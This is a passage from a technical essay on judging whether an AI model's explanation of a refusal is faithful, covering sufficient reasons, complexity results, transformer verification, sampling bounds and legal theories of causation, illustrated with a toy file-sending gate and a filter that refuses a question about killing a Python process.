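| kill, Python | (6 + 9)/20 | 0.75 | no |
| kill, process | (6 + 9)/20 | 0.75 | no |
| Python, process | (9 + 0)/20 | 0.45 | no |
| kill | (70 + 6 + 6 + 9)/100 | 0.91 | yes |

The deletion procedure starts with all three words. Dropping any one of them takes the rate below 0.9, so it keeps all three, whatever order it tries them in. But "kill" is sufficient by itself. The procedure misses this because it drops one word at a time, and to reach "kill" alone it would first have to accept a pair of words that fails the test.

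Izza and colleagues call a set like the three words locally minimal, meaning that we can't drop any single factor but may be able to drop several at once. In their experiments with simple classifiers, locally minimal sets were usually minimal in the full sense, so deletion is a useful shortcut. To be certain, an evaluator may have to check every smaller set and sample separately for each one.

The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations fails too, because its proof assumes that every set containing a sufficient reason is also sufficient. Here the pair "kill" and "Python" contains a sufficient reason but is not sufficient.

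We could restore the gate's logic by requiring every alternative, instead of the average, to have a refusal rate of at least t. Adding a factor to a sufficient reason would then keep it sufficient, because it would only narrow the range of alternatives. But a single harmless rewording that the model usually answers would disqualify a reason, which is also why robust sufficient reasons are so rare in free text. The average is more practical, but it hides variation. The 0.91 for "kill" combines requests the model always refuses with others it refuses only 60% of the time.

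### A definition of a faithful refusal explanation

These choices can be written into the definition. Before looking at any explanation, the evaluator fixes a list of factors, a distribution of alternative requests and a threshold t, along with the model version, its settings and what counts as a refusal. The model must refuse the actual request at a rate of at least t, since otherwise there is no settled refusal to explain. An explanation is then faithful, relative to those choices, if the facts it cites pass three tests:

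1. Truth: every cited fact is on the list of factors and is true of the actual request.
2. Guarantee: among the alternative requests that share the cited facts, the average refusal rate is at least t.
3. Minimality: no proper subset of the cited facts passes the guarantee test.

If an explanation offers several separate reasons, each must pass the test by itself. For a permission, we measure how often the model answers in full instead of how often it refuses.

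In the invented example, "because your request contains the word 'kill'" passes all three tests at a threshold of 0.9. An explanation that cites all three words fails the minimality test. The explanation about illegal or harmful activities fails the truth test, so the evaluator can reject it without sampling any replies.

One objection is that an evaluator who sets the threshold, the alternatives and the list of possible explanations can choose the verdict. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would leave no refusal to explain, because the model refuses the Python question itself only 90% of the time. Drawing the alternatives from a programming forum could make the word "kill" insufficient, and leaving single words off the list would exclude "kill" as an explanation without testing it.

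Published results also depend on the standard. Nguyen and colleagues found self-explanations generally insufficient, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the explanations of 18 models improved predictions of how those models would respond to altered inputs, by 11% to 37% on its measure. It still classes 5% to 15% of the explanations as egregiously misleading. The two results are compatible, since an explanation can improve a prediction without containing enough information to determine the output. A company could therefore report a more favorable result by testing for prediction instead of sufficiency.

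Simpler tests depend on the same choices, even when nobody states them. Anyone who deletes a word and checks whether the model still refuses has chosen words as the factors, a blank as the alternative and, if they take only one sample, a very crude threshold. Even for a gate, the sufficient reasons depended on which requests we counted as possible. When evaluators state their choices in advance, others can dispute those choices or repeat the test with different ones.

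The purpose of the explanation also limits which choices are reasonable. If it is meant to help users rephrase a request, the alternatives should resemble what those users would send, and the factors should be things they can recognize in their own message. An evaluator can then vary the choices within these limits and report which verdicts change. The "harmful activities" explanation fails for every distribution and threshold, because stopping a program is not a harmful activity. The verdict on "kill" changes with the distribution. The word is nearly always enough for a refusal in general chat, but on a programming forum something else in the message must also matter.

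## How hard sufficient reasons are to compute

Once an evaluator has fixed the factors, the alternatives and the threshold, someone still has to run the tests. For the file-sending gate, this meant looking at sixteen requests. Each extra yes/no factor doubles that number, and 300 factors allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Whether a computer can avoid going through them all depends on the kind of decider and on the task:

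- checking whether a proposed set of factors guarantees the decision
- finding one sufficient reason of any size
- finding a smallest sufficient reason.

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A task is polynomial if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, so doubling the number of factors might multiply the work by four or eight. Four classes of harder questions matter here:

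- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof, but checking the proof may require answering NP questions along the way.
- NP^PP is similar, but checking the proof may require finding out whether most of an enormous number of cases have some property.

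A question is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every question in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any question complete for one of these four classes. The results below assume, as most computer scientists do, that none exists.

### Trees, points systems and networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of decider with yes/no factors. A decision tree checks one factor at a time. A perceptron adds up points for the factors and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network passes the factors through several layers of such sums, as modern neural networks do. The table gives the paper's results, except for the second row, which follows from the first because the deletion procedure needs only one check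 per factor.

| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find one sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | one coNP-complete check per factor |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

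The entries for smallest reasons and smallest changes refer to the yes-or-no version of each task, such as "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five factors?"

Sufficient reasons are easy to compute for perceptrons because the factors don't interact. Suppose a filter gives 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for five warning signs and refuses any request with at least 8 points, and a request shows all five signs. To check a proposed reason, we assume the worst case for the signs it leaves out, which is that they are absent, and see whether the remaining points total at least 8. To find a smallest reason, we add signs from most points to fewest until the total reaches 8. The 6-point sign isn't enough alone, but adding the 5-point sign brings the total to 11, so a smallest reason has two signs.

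In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason but hard to find the smallest one. A set of facts about a refused request guarantees the refusal exactly when, for every leaf that allows requests, at least one fact in the set contradicts an answer on the path to that leaf. A computer can check this one leaf at a time. When searching for the smallest set, a fact that rules out many leaves may still be a bad choice if other facts in the set rule out the same ones, and the number of combinations to compare can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

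### Why checking is hard for a network

A guarantee covers every request that shares certain facts, so one exception refutes it. Suppose someone claims that the word "kill" guarantees a refusal by a multilayer network. If the claim is false, the network allows some request containing the word. Anyone who has that request can confirm the exception by running the network once, which is why the question belongs to coNP. If the claim is true, no such request exists, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every network.

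It is also as hard as any question in coNP, because a network can encode any logic puzzle. Barceló and colleagues show how to build logical operations from the units of an ordinary network, which add up weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. A unit that computes 1 − x turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it acts as "not". A unit that adds up n yes/no inputs and subtracts n − 1 outputs 1 only if all of them are 1, so it acts as "and". Someone could therefore build a network that refuses every request containing "kill" unless the other factors solve a given puzzle. To check whether "kill" guarantees a refusal, we would have to find out whether the puzzle has a solution.

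Finding a smallest sufficient reason requires searching through sets of factors and checking whether a set guarantees the decision. The check alone is coNP-complete, and combining it with the search puts the whole task in Σ₂ᵖ.

These results concern the worst case. A safety filter trained on real requests probably doesn't contain a hidden logic puzzle, and a clever search might explain most of its decisions quickly. In their 2025 paper on baseline, robust and probabilistic sufficient reasons, Bassan and colleagues note that these limits don't directly apply to the running time of approximate methods. But no method can be guaranteed to be both fast and correct for every network, so anyone who claims to have found the smallest reason for a network's refusal needs to say how they know it is the smallest.

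### Accepting a longer reason, or a few exceptions

Brevity matters only to the reader, so we might settle for a reason that is nearly the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that even this is hard for neural networks. Let n be the number of factors. A method can always return the whole input, which is at most n times as large as the smallest reason, but this is useless. For baseline and probabilistic reasons, it is NP-hard to guarantee a reason at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest, for any ε > 0. For robust reasons, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee one at most n^(1/2−ε) times as large. With 10,000 factors, the square root of n is 100, so a bound of about this size would let a method return 100 words when one would do.

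They also show that the difficulty of finding a smallest reason depends on what replaces the other factors. The problem is NP-complete for baseline reasons, which need only one test each. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for robust reasons and NP^PP-hard for probabilistic ones. These results hold for continuous inputs as well as yes/no factors.

Allowing exceptions often makes reasons harder to find. Checking a probabilistic reason exactly means counting the cases in which the decision stays the same. With a points system, we would have to count how many combinations of the remaining signs reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that this counting is easy for a decision tree but very hard for a perceptron, the reverse of the result for smallest reasons. They add that an efficient method can approximate the count for perceptrons, but not for multilayer networks.

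*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a probabilistic reason with no superfluous factor is NP-hard even in a decision tree, where the probabilities are easy to compute. Removing one factor at a time can stop before it reaches a shorter reason, as in the example with "kill", "Python" and "process".

Arenas and colleagues also identified easier cases. One is a monotone tree, in which changing a factor from "no" to "yes" can change the decision in only one direction. Many safety rules have this form, since an extra warning sign should never turn a refusal into a permission. Removing one factor at a time works for these trees. Another is a tree whose branches share few factors with the rest of the tree, where even a smallest reason takes only polynomial time to find. For other trees, they translated the problem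 into logical formulas and found that existing solvers could handle practical examples.

Approximating the smallest probabilistic reason is hard for decision trees too. Kozachinskiy (2023) shows in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that, under an assumption slightly stronger than the usual one, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell two situations apart. In the first, a tiny set of factors preserves the decision in, say, 99% of cases. In the second, preserving it in even 1% of cases takes nearly all the factors.

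In practice, evaluators can often accept the locally minimal sets that this procedure finds. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets had no superfluous factors at all. Their own methods, which use sampling and approximate counting, also work on random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and on small networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. For those networks, allowing exceptions made the explanations one third to two thirds shorter.

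### Reasons for all decisions at once

*Unifying Formal Explanations* found in 2026 that some of these problems become much easier if we ask about decisions across all requests instead of a single decision. The paper calls a set of factors a global probabilistic reason if knowing their values is usually enough to determine the decision, on average over all requests. For example, an auditor might find that three factors account for most of a filter's decisions.

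The deletion procedure works for global reasons because adding a factor never lowers the average. Suppose a filter refuses 60 of 100 requests. If we draw two at random, with replacement, the chance that they get the same decision is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Now suppose we split the requests by whether they mention software, and the filter refuses all 50 that don't and 10 of the 50 that do. When both requests come from the same half, the chance of a match is 1 in the first half and 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 in the second, which averages 0.84. In general, if a filter refuses a share r of a group, the chance of a match is r² + (1 − r)². This function curves upward, so splitting a group can't lower the average.

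But for one of the ten refused requests that mention software, holding that mention fixed lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 20%. The procedure can therefore fail because of something specific to one request, even when the average improves.

If the alternatives come from a fixed list of recorded requests, a computer can find a global reason with no unnecessary factors in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. If the factors vary independently, it can also find a global reason whose size is within a bounded multiple of the smallest. For a reason behind a single decision by a neural network, both tasks remain intractable, and no bounded approximation exists even when the list contains only one request. The global results help auditors but not someone who wants to know why a particular question was refused, because a filter that usually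 reacts to violent wording may have reacted to something else in that case.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use "global sufficient reason" differently, to mean a condition that guarantees a certain decision for every request that meets it. Their conditions can also compare factors. In their example, a bank approves any applicant who has a stable job and whose debt status matches their credit history (debt with good credit, or no debt with poor credit). Checking such a condition is easy for perceptrons and coNP-complete for multilayer networks.

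Checking an explanation that uses comparisons is also coNP-complete for binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Barceló and colleagues had shown that checking a plain list of facts takes polynomial time for these diagrams, so the added difficulty comes from the comparisons. A rule such as "the sender and the recipient must be in the same department" is natural in an office, but an explanation that uses such a comparison may be much harder to check than one that only lists facts.

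### The size of the problem for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and we want to know whether one part of a message guarantees a refusal whatever appears in 20 other positions. Those positions can be filled in (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ ways. Checking all of these messages at a billion a second would take 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

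An outsider who can only send messages and read the replies has no general shortcut. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a method that never wrongly certifies a model may, in the worst case, have to query every possible input, because any untried message could be the exception. They propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that we can analyze with standard tools. So far, they have worked this out for single-layer language models. Building the automaton also requires a table of the model's outputs for every pair of texts up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, this table would have about 10²⁰ entries.

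Someone with access to the model's weights can do better by calculating how its internal numbers change when the input changes. This is called verification, and it is a mature field for ordinary neural networks. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, trace much of the difficulty to attention, the operation that sets how much weight each token gets. These weights must add up to one, so changing any token affects all the weights. Exact methods don't scale to attention, and practical ones calculate a range that is certain to contain the true output but may be much too wide.

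Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the exact range for one step of this calculation and tested the result on small models that read handwritten digits. They measured the share of correctly classified images for which the method could prove that small changes to the pixels would not change the classification. This share rose from 20.3% to 77.8% when the models only had to distinguish 0 from 1, and from 0.1% to 1.2% with all ten digits.

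Progress on text is similar. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". They tested ten models, each with at most six layers, that judge whether a review is positive, and varied one word at a time. On the deepest models, their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could. A model that such a method fails to certify may still be fine, because the range of outputs the method calculates may include some that never occur.

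The largest model in these studies is GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verified the smaller GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from input to output, then applied its method to GPT-2 medium, which took about 2,700 seconds per example. The method certified 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. For the deeper layers, the calculation also relies on a sampled estimate with a safety margin.

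These methods cover only very small changes to the input, which is a bigger obstacle than the size of the models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the methods certify that the output is stable when those numbers shift slightly. The shifts in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No other text lies within that range, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. We also can't use it to choose between reasons. If the model refuses everywhere in such a small region, the empty set is a sufficient reason there, because the decision stays the same with nothing held fixed. To show that "kill" was sufficient and "Python" was not, we would need guarantees about messages with different words.

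### Four ways around the problem

An evaluator can use a short list of named factors instead of tokens. With 20 yes/no factors, the deletion procedure examines 20 sets instead of all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Checking a set may involve many requests, but the factors have only 1,048,576 possible combinations of values. A company could run its filter on all of them, store the decisions and compute even the smallest sufficient reasons from the table. However, the explanation can then include only factors on the list. Someone also has to write a request for each combination, and the filter might treat another wording of the same combination differently.

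Sampling replaces the guarantee with an estimate. Suppose we draw n alternative requests at random, send each to the model once and record the share it refuses. Kozachinskiy's proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often such a share is far from the true rate. Counting errors in both directions, the chance of being off by 0.05 or more is at most

2 × e^(−2 × 0.05² × n)

For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 requests are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible messages, so 738 is enough whether there are a million or 10¹⁰⁰. To run 20 deletion checks and be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.05, we need 1,337 requests per check, or 26,740 in total. A developer can run that many requests, but it is too many to run routinely for every refusal.

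Sampling is bad at finding rare exceptions. If the model answers one in a thousand of the alternatives, 738 independent draws have a 0.999⁷³⁸ ≈ 0.48 chance of missing all of these cases. We would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Missed exceptions hardly matter to a user who wants to know which word to change, but they matter a great deal to a security team because an attacker will look for them deliberately.

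A developer can also train a network to output a sufficient reason along with each decision, as Bassan and colleagues did. In their method, sufficient subset training, the network gives every part of the input a score between 0 and 1, and the parts that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. The network then processes the input again with the other parts replaced. Training rewards the network for deciding correctly, for making the same decision both times, and for keeping the scores low so that the reason stays short.

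The trained networks produced reasons in a fraction of a millisecond for images and about a millisecond for text, while methods that search for a reason afterward often took seconds or minutes. The quality of the reasons varied. The table shows results for three image tasks and two text tasks. "Held up" is the share of reasons that preserved the decision when other values replaced the rest of the input.

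| Task | What replaced the rest | Share of input in the reason | Held up | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | the most disruptive small changes found | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | the same | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | the same | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | a blank token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
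| Film reviews | random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | a blank token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

A reason that contains half the words of a review explains little. For film reviews with blanks, an older search method called SIS did about as well, with shorter reasons that held up 97.9% of the time, but it took 15 seconds to find each one. On the sentence task, its reasons held up only 49% of the time. The training takes roughly twice as much compute, and its results are tested rather than proved. Bassan and colleagues' text models were classifiers with a fixed set of outputs, so we don't yet know whether their method would work for a chat model that writes its refusals in free text.

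Finally, a developer can let a gate make the decision, as in Arunkumar V's rule systems, where a computer could find every sufficient reason. This can still be hard in the worst case for gates with hundreds of factors, but developers can keep the rules simple. However, a gate can't interpret text, so something else has to determine that a file is confidential or that a question is about weapons before the gate can apply its rule. If a language model does this, we can compute exactly why the gate denied the request ("because the file is confidential"), but not why the model labeled the file confidential. That hardly matters for a rule about account status, since a database supplies the fact, but it matters much more for a rule about dangerous questions, where labeling the question as dangerous is most of the decision.

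### Testing a reason that someone has stated

Most of this difficulty comes from searching for the best reason or proving that a reason has no exceptions. A stated explanation already gives a set of factors, so an evaluator only has to look for a request that shares the stated facts but gets the opposite decision. Request 3 was such a counterexample to the assistant's claim that confidential files may not go to recipients outside the company. Finding a counterexample may take ingenuity, but confirming it takes one run of the gate.

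Checking a language model's explanation takes a little more work, because the explanation may mean only that the stated facts usually lead to a refusal. Suppose the claimed refusal rate is at least 90%, and the model refuses 35 of 50 randomly drawn requests that share the stated facts. If the true rate were at least 90%, the probability of a share of 70% or less would be at most e^(−2 × 0.2² × 50) = e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Fifty replies are therefore enough to reject the explanation with some confidence. If the model refused all 50 requests, the claim would have passed a fair test, though rare exceptions could remain.

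Claims about specific changes are even easier to check. If the explanation for a refusal is that the model would have answered had the user written "stop" instead of "kill", anyone with access to the model can make the change and see whether it answers, repeating the test a few times if its answers vary between runs. The test doesn't require finding the smallest change that reverses a network's decision, which is NP-complete, or proving that the stated reason is the shortest one available, which a developer can't be expected to do for a language model.

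## Where accounts of causation disagree

Courts also usually test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have occurred without a given fact. If it would not have, the fact is a cause under this "but-for" test. The test is meant to identify an actual cause, which is what brought about the outcome in a particular case, rather than what tends to bring about such outcomes. Many people would call an explanation of a refusal faithful if it gives the actual cause. Whether sufficient reasons meet that standard depends on the account of causation.

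The disagreement goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as an object followed by another, where everything like the first is followed by something like the second. He then added, as if it were the same thing, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that the first definition makes a cause sufficient for its effect, while the second makes it necessary. In Request 1, a suspended account tries to send a confidential file outside the company without approval. The suspension meets the first definition because it is sufficient for the denial, but it fails the second because the gate would have denied the request without it.

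### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Under the but-for test, the denial of Request 1 has no cause, because changing any one fact leaves one of the two grounds for denial in place. Wright and Puppe describe the same problem with two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire is a but-for cause, yet almost everyone treats both as causes, and only a few courts refuse to.

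In 1959 the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker kind of necessity. A condition may be needed to complete a set of conditions that is jointly sufficient for the outcome, even if the outcome would have occurred without it. Richard Wright developed this idea in 1985 into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's version. A fact is a cause under the NESS test if there is a set of conditions, all of which actually held, that

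1. includes the fact,
2. is sufficient for the outcome, and
3. is not sufficient without the fact.

For Request 1, S passes the test because {S} is sufficient and the empty set is not. D passes because {D, C, not U} is sufficient and {C, not U} is not. C and the missing approval (not U) pass in the same way. The test therefore identifies four causes, while the but-for test identifies none.

If "sufficient" means that the facts guarantee the decision, the NESS test picks out exactly the facts that belong to at least one sufficient reason. Every fact in a sufficient reason passes the test because the reason guarantees the decision and would not do so without that fact. Conversely, if a fact passes the test, some set of facts guarantees the decision but no longer does so once that fact is removed. The deletion procedure shrinks this set to a sufficient reason that still contains the fact, because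 no part of the set guarantees the decision without it.

Accounts of causation also disagree about factors that come in amounts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses an example of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. Similarly, suppose a filter adds up risk scores and refuses any request that totals at least 14, and a request scores 15 for weapons and 13 for fraud. The weapons score guarantees the refusal by itself and the fraud score does not, so the weapons score is the only sufficient reason. By the reasoning Wright applies to such cases, the fraud score is also a cause, because the request scores "at least 1 for weapons", and that description guarantees a refusal only when combined with the 13 for fraud. Puppe rejects this use of "at least". An evaluator therefore takes a side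 in their dispute by deciding whether to include "scores at least 1 for weapons" in the list of factors.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, published in 2005, describe a case with variables and equations. Each equation computes one variable from others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we set it to a new value and recompute everything that depends on it. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

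1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. We can choose a set W of other variables, and values for them, such that (a) the outcome does not occur if we give W these values and also change X, and (b) the outcome does occur if X stays as it was, whichever of the changes to W we make and whichever of the remaining variables we return to their actual values.
3. No proper subset of X meets the first two conditions.

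Part (a) is a but-for test that we may run in altered circumstances. Part (b) ensures that the alterations reveal the effect of X rather than create it.

To show that the outside recipient (D) caused the denial of Request 1, we lift the suspension. The gate then allows the request if the recipient is a colleague and denies it if the recipient is an outsider. With an outside recipient, the gate denies the request whether or not we lift the suspension, so D passes. C and the missing approval pass by the same argument, and the suspension passes if we instead change the recipient to a colleague. The 2005 definition thus names the same four causes as the NESS test.

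The two accounts always agree for a gate whose factors are yes/no and do not influence one another. A cause and the facts outside W together guarantee the decision, by part (b), but those facts do not guarantee it without the cause, by part (a). The cause is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set.

Accounts of causation can disagree when a factor has three values. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The only sufficient reason the lamp is on is that B and C are both at −1. But A's position is also a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, because if B had been at 1, the lamp would have been on with A at 1 and off with A at 0.

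Halpern's modified definition blocks this argument by restricting the second condition. We may hold other variables fixed while we change X, but only at the values they actually had. B was not 1, so we cannot set it to 1 to make A matter. Part (b) then holds automatically, so the definition no longer needs it.

For the file-sending gate, the causes under the 2015 definition are exactly the contrastive explanations:

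1. The gate's four factors do not influence one another. If we change some of them, the others keep their actual values anyway, so holding them fixed makes no difference.
2. The second condition therefore requires only that some change to X reverse the denial while everything else stays as it was. This is the reversal test for a contrastive explanation.
3. The third condition requires that no smaller set pass, which is the minimality test.

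The causes of the denial of Request 1 are thus the pairs {S, D}, {S, C} and {S, U}, and no single fact is a cause. Halpern calls each member of a pair "part of a cause" and suggests that people often mean such parts when they speak of causes in ordinary speech. The parts are the same four facts that pass the NESS test, because of the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Halpern sees it as an advantage that his definition distinguishes cases like Request 1 from cases like Request 2, where each of the three facts is a cause by itself.

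Wright and Puppe criticize older legal tests that group facts in a similar way. They object that the group can include irrelevant facts, and that it is illogical to call the group a cause while denying that its members are causes. The minimality condition meets the first objection, since adding the file's name to {S, D} would make the set larger than it needs to be. The second objection has some force against using these causes as explanations. "The gate denied the request because the account is suspended and the recipient is outside the company" states a complete cause under the 2015 definition. But it combines one whole ground for denial with one of the three facts that make up another, and a reader would not guess that the suspension alone was enough.

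The derivation above also fails if the factors influence one another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 definition to neural networks in this situation. Suppose that suspending an account cancels the user's approvals, that reinstating it restores them, and that the sender of Request 1 had approved the file before the suspension. Reinstating the account would then be enough to get the file sent. The suspension is a but-for cause and, under the 2015 definition, the only cause. Anyone who treated the four factors as independent would tell the user to fix two things when only one fix is needed.

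Another problem is that an approval can count as a cause of a permission even when it was not needed. Suppose an account in good standing sends a colleague an ordinary file, which needs no approval, and the user has approved the send anyway. The approval belongs to a sufficient reason, {not S, U}, so it is a cause of the permission under the NESS test and the 2005 definition, and part of a cause under the 2015 definition. The standard example is a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* points out that this story has the same equations as a fire with two sufficient causes, so a definition that uses only the equations must treat the two stories alike.

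Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of what is normal to repair this defect. In a later version, written with Christopher Hitchcock, a hypothetical situation can show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. The approval would have mattered only if the file had been confidential and the recipient an outsider. If such requests are unusual enough, the approval no longer counts as a cause. This matches how people talk, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concedes that whoever ranks the situations by normality can make any causal claim false. A company could use that freedom to remove embarrassing causes from its explanations. Sufficient reasons leave less room for this, but they also list safeguards that were not needed.

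### Probabilities and degrees

Pearl's other approach measures how strongly an outcome depends on a fact. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for a fact and an outcome that can each be true or false:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the fact, given that both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the fact would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
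- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would occur with the fact and would not occur without it.

These depend on how common each kind of request is. If all sixteen possible requests to the file-sending gate are equally likely, the values are:

| Fact | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: suspended | 7/8 | 1 | 7/8 |
| D: outside recipient | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
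| C: confidential | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Not U: no approval | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The gate denies all eight requests from suspended accounts and would allow seven of them if the accounts were in good standing, which gives the 7/8. The exception is Request 1. For that request alone, the probability of necessity is zero for every fact, just as the but-for test finds no cause. These figures would help someone find which rule accounts for most of the gate's denials, but they are of little use in explaining a single overdetermined denial.

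*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tries to combine Pearl's quantities with Halpern's definition, which has no comparable sufficiency requirement. Under the 2015 definition, "the file is confidential" is a complete cause of the denial of Request 2, because changing the file would reverse the decision. But the gate allowed Request 3, in which the file was also confidential. An explanation of a refusal can therefore give an actual cause and still fail the guarantee test.

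Some researchers in explainable AI go further and try to express most explanation methods, including rule lists, counterfactuals and scores for individual factors, in terms of necessity and sufficiency. They define a fact's sufficiency for an outcome as the share of cases with the fact that have the outcome, and its necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that have the fact. If the sixteen requests are equally likely, the suspension has a sufficiency of 8/8 and a necessity of 8/9, since one of the nine denials involves an account in good standing. The combination of D, C and no approval has a sufficiency of 2/2 but a necessity of only 2/9.

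In this scheme, sufficient reasons are minimal sets of facts with a sufficiency of 1, and probabilistic sufficient reasons are sets that reach a lower threshold. The user can also rank the candidates by something other than length, such as how hard each fact is to change. But necessity in this sense is a weak test on its own. An outside recipient scores 5/9 because it appears in five of the nine denials, although it made the difference in only one of them. "The request concerns a file" scores 1 because it is true of every request.

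In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation in a single case as a matter of degree. A fact's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that fact. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

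In Request 1, every fact has a responsibility of 1/2 because one other change makes it decisive. Changing the recipient, the file or the approval makes the suspension decisive, and lifting the suspension makes each of the other three decisive. In Request 2, each of the three facts has a responsibility of 1. In the request that shows all 20 warning signs when ten are enough, we would have to remove ten others to make any one sign decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/11.

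The equal scores for Request 1 may seem wrong, since the suspension is sufficient alone and the other facts are sufficient only together. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests counting how many different changes would make a fact decisive. For each fact in Request 1, the other three factors have seven combinations besides the actual one. The suspension is decisive in all seven, and the outside recipient in only one. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) scores an explanation as one divided by its number of elements. Applied to sufficient reasons, this gives {S} a score of 1 and {D, C, not U} a score of 1/3. This score rewards short reasons, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure falls as the number of other obstacles rises.

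### A gate that stops at the first check

Suppose the gate looks up the account first. If the account is suspended, it denies the request and stops. Otherwise, it checks the recipient, the file and the approval. This gate makes the same decisions as the original on all sixteen requests, so the sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are the same too. But on Request 1, it never reached the second check, and only the suspension caused the denial.

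Philosophers call this preemption. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's throw is also accurate, so the bottle would have shattered a moment later without Suzy's throw. Nearly everyone still says that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

To apply the 2015 definition, we need a variable for the step that did not happen. Let R mean that the second check ran and found a reason to deny:

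R = ¬S ∧ D ∧ C ∧ ¬U

deny = S ∨ R

1. The account in Request 1 is suspended, so R is false.
2. We hold R at its actual value, false, and lift the suspension. Now neither S nor R is true, so the gate allows the request. The suspension is therefore a cause by itself.
3. No change to D, C or U can reverse the denial while the account is suspended. A set that contains S and another fact isn't minimal, because S passes alone. The other three facts are thus neither causes nor parts of causes.

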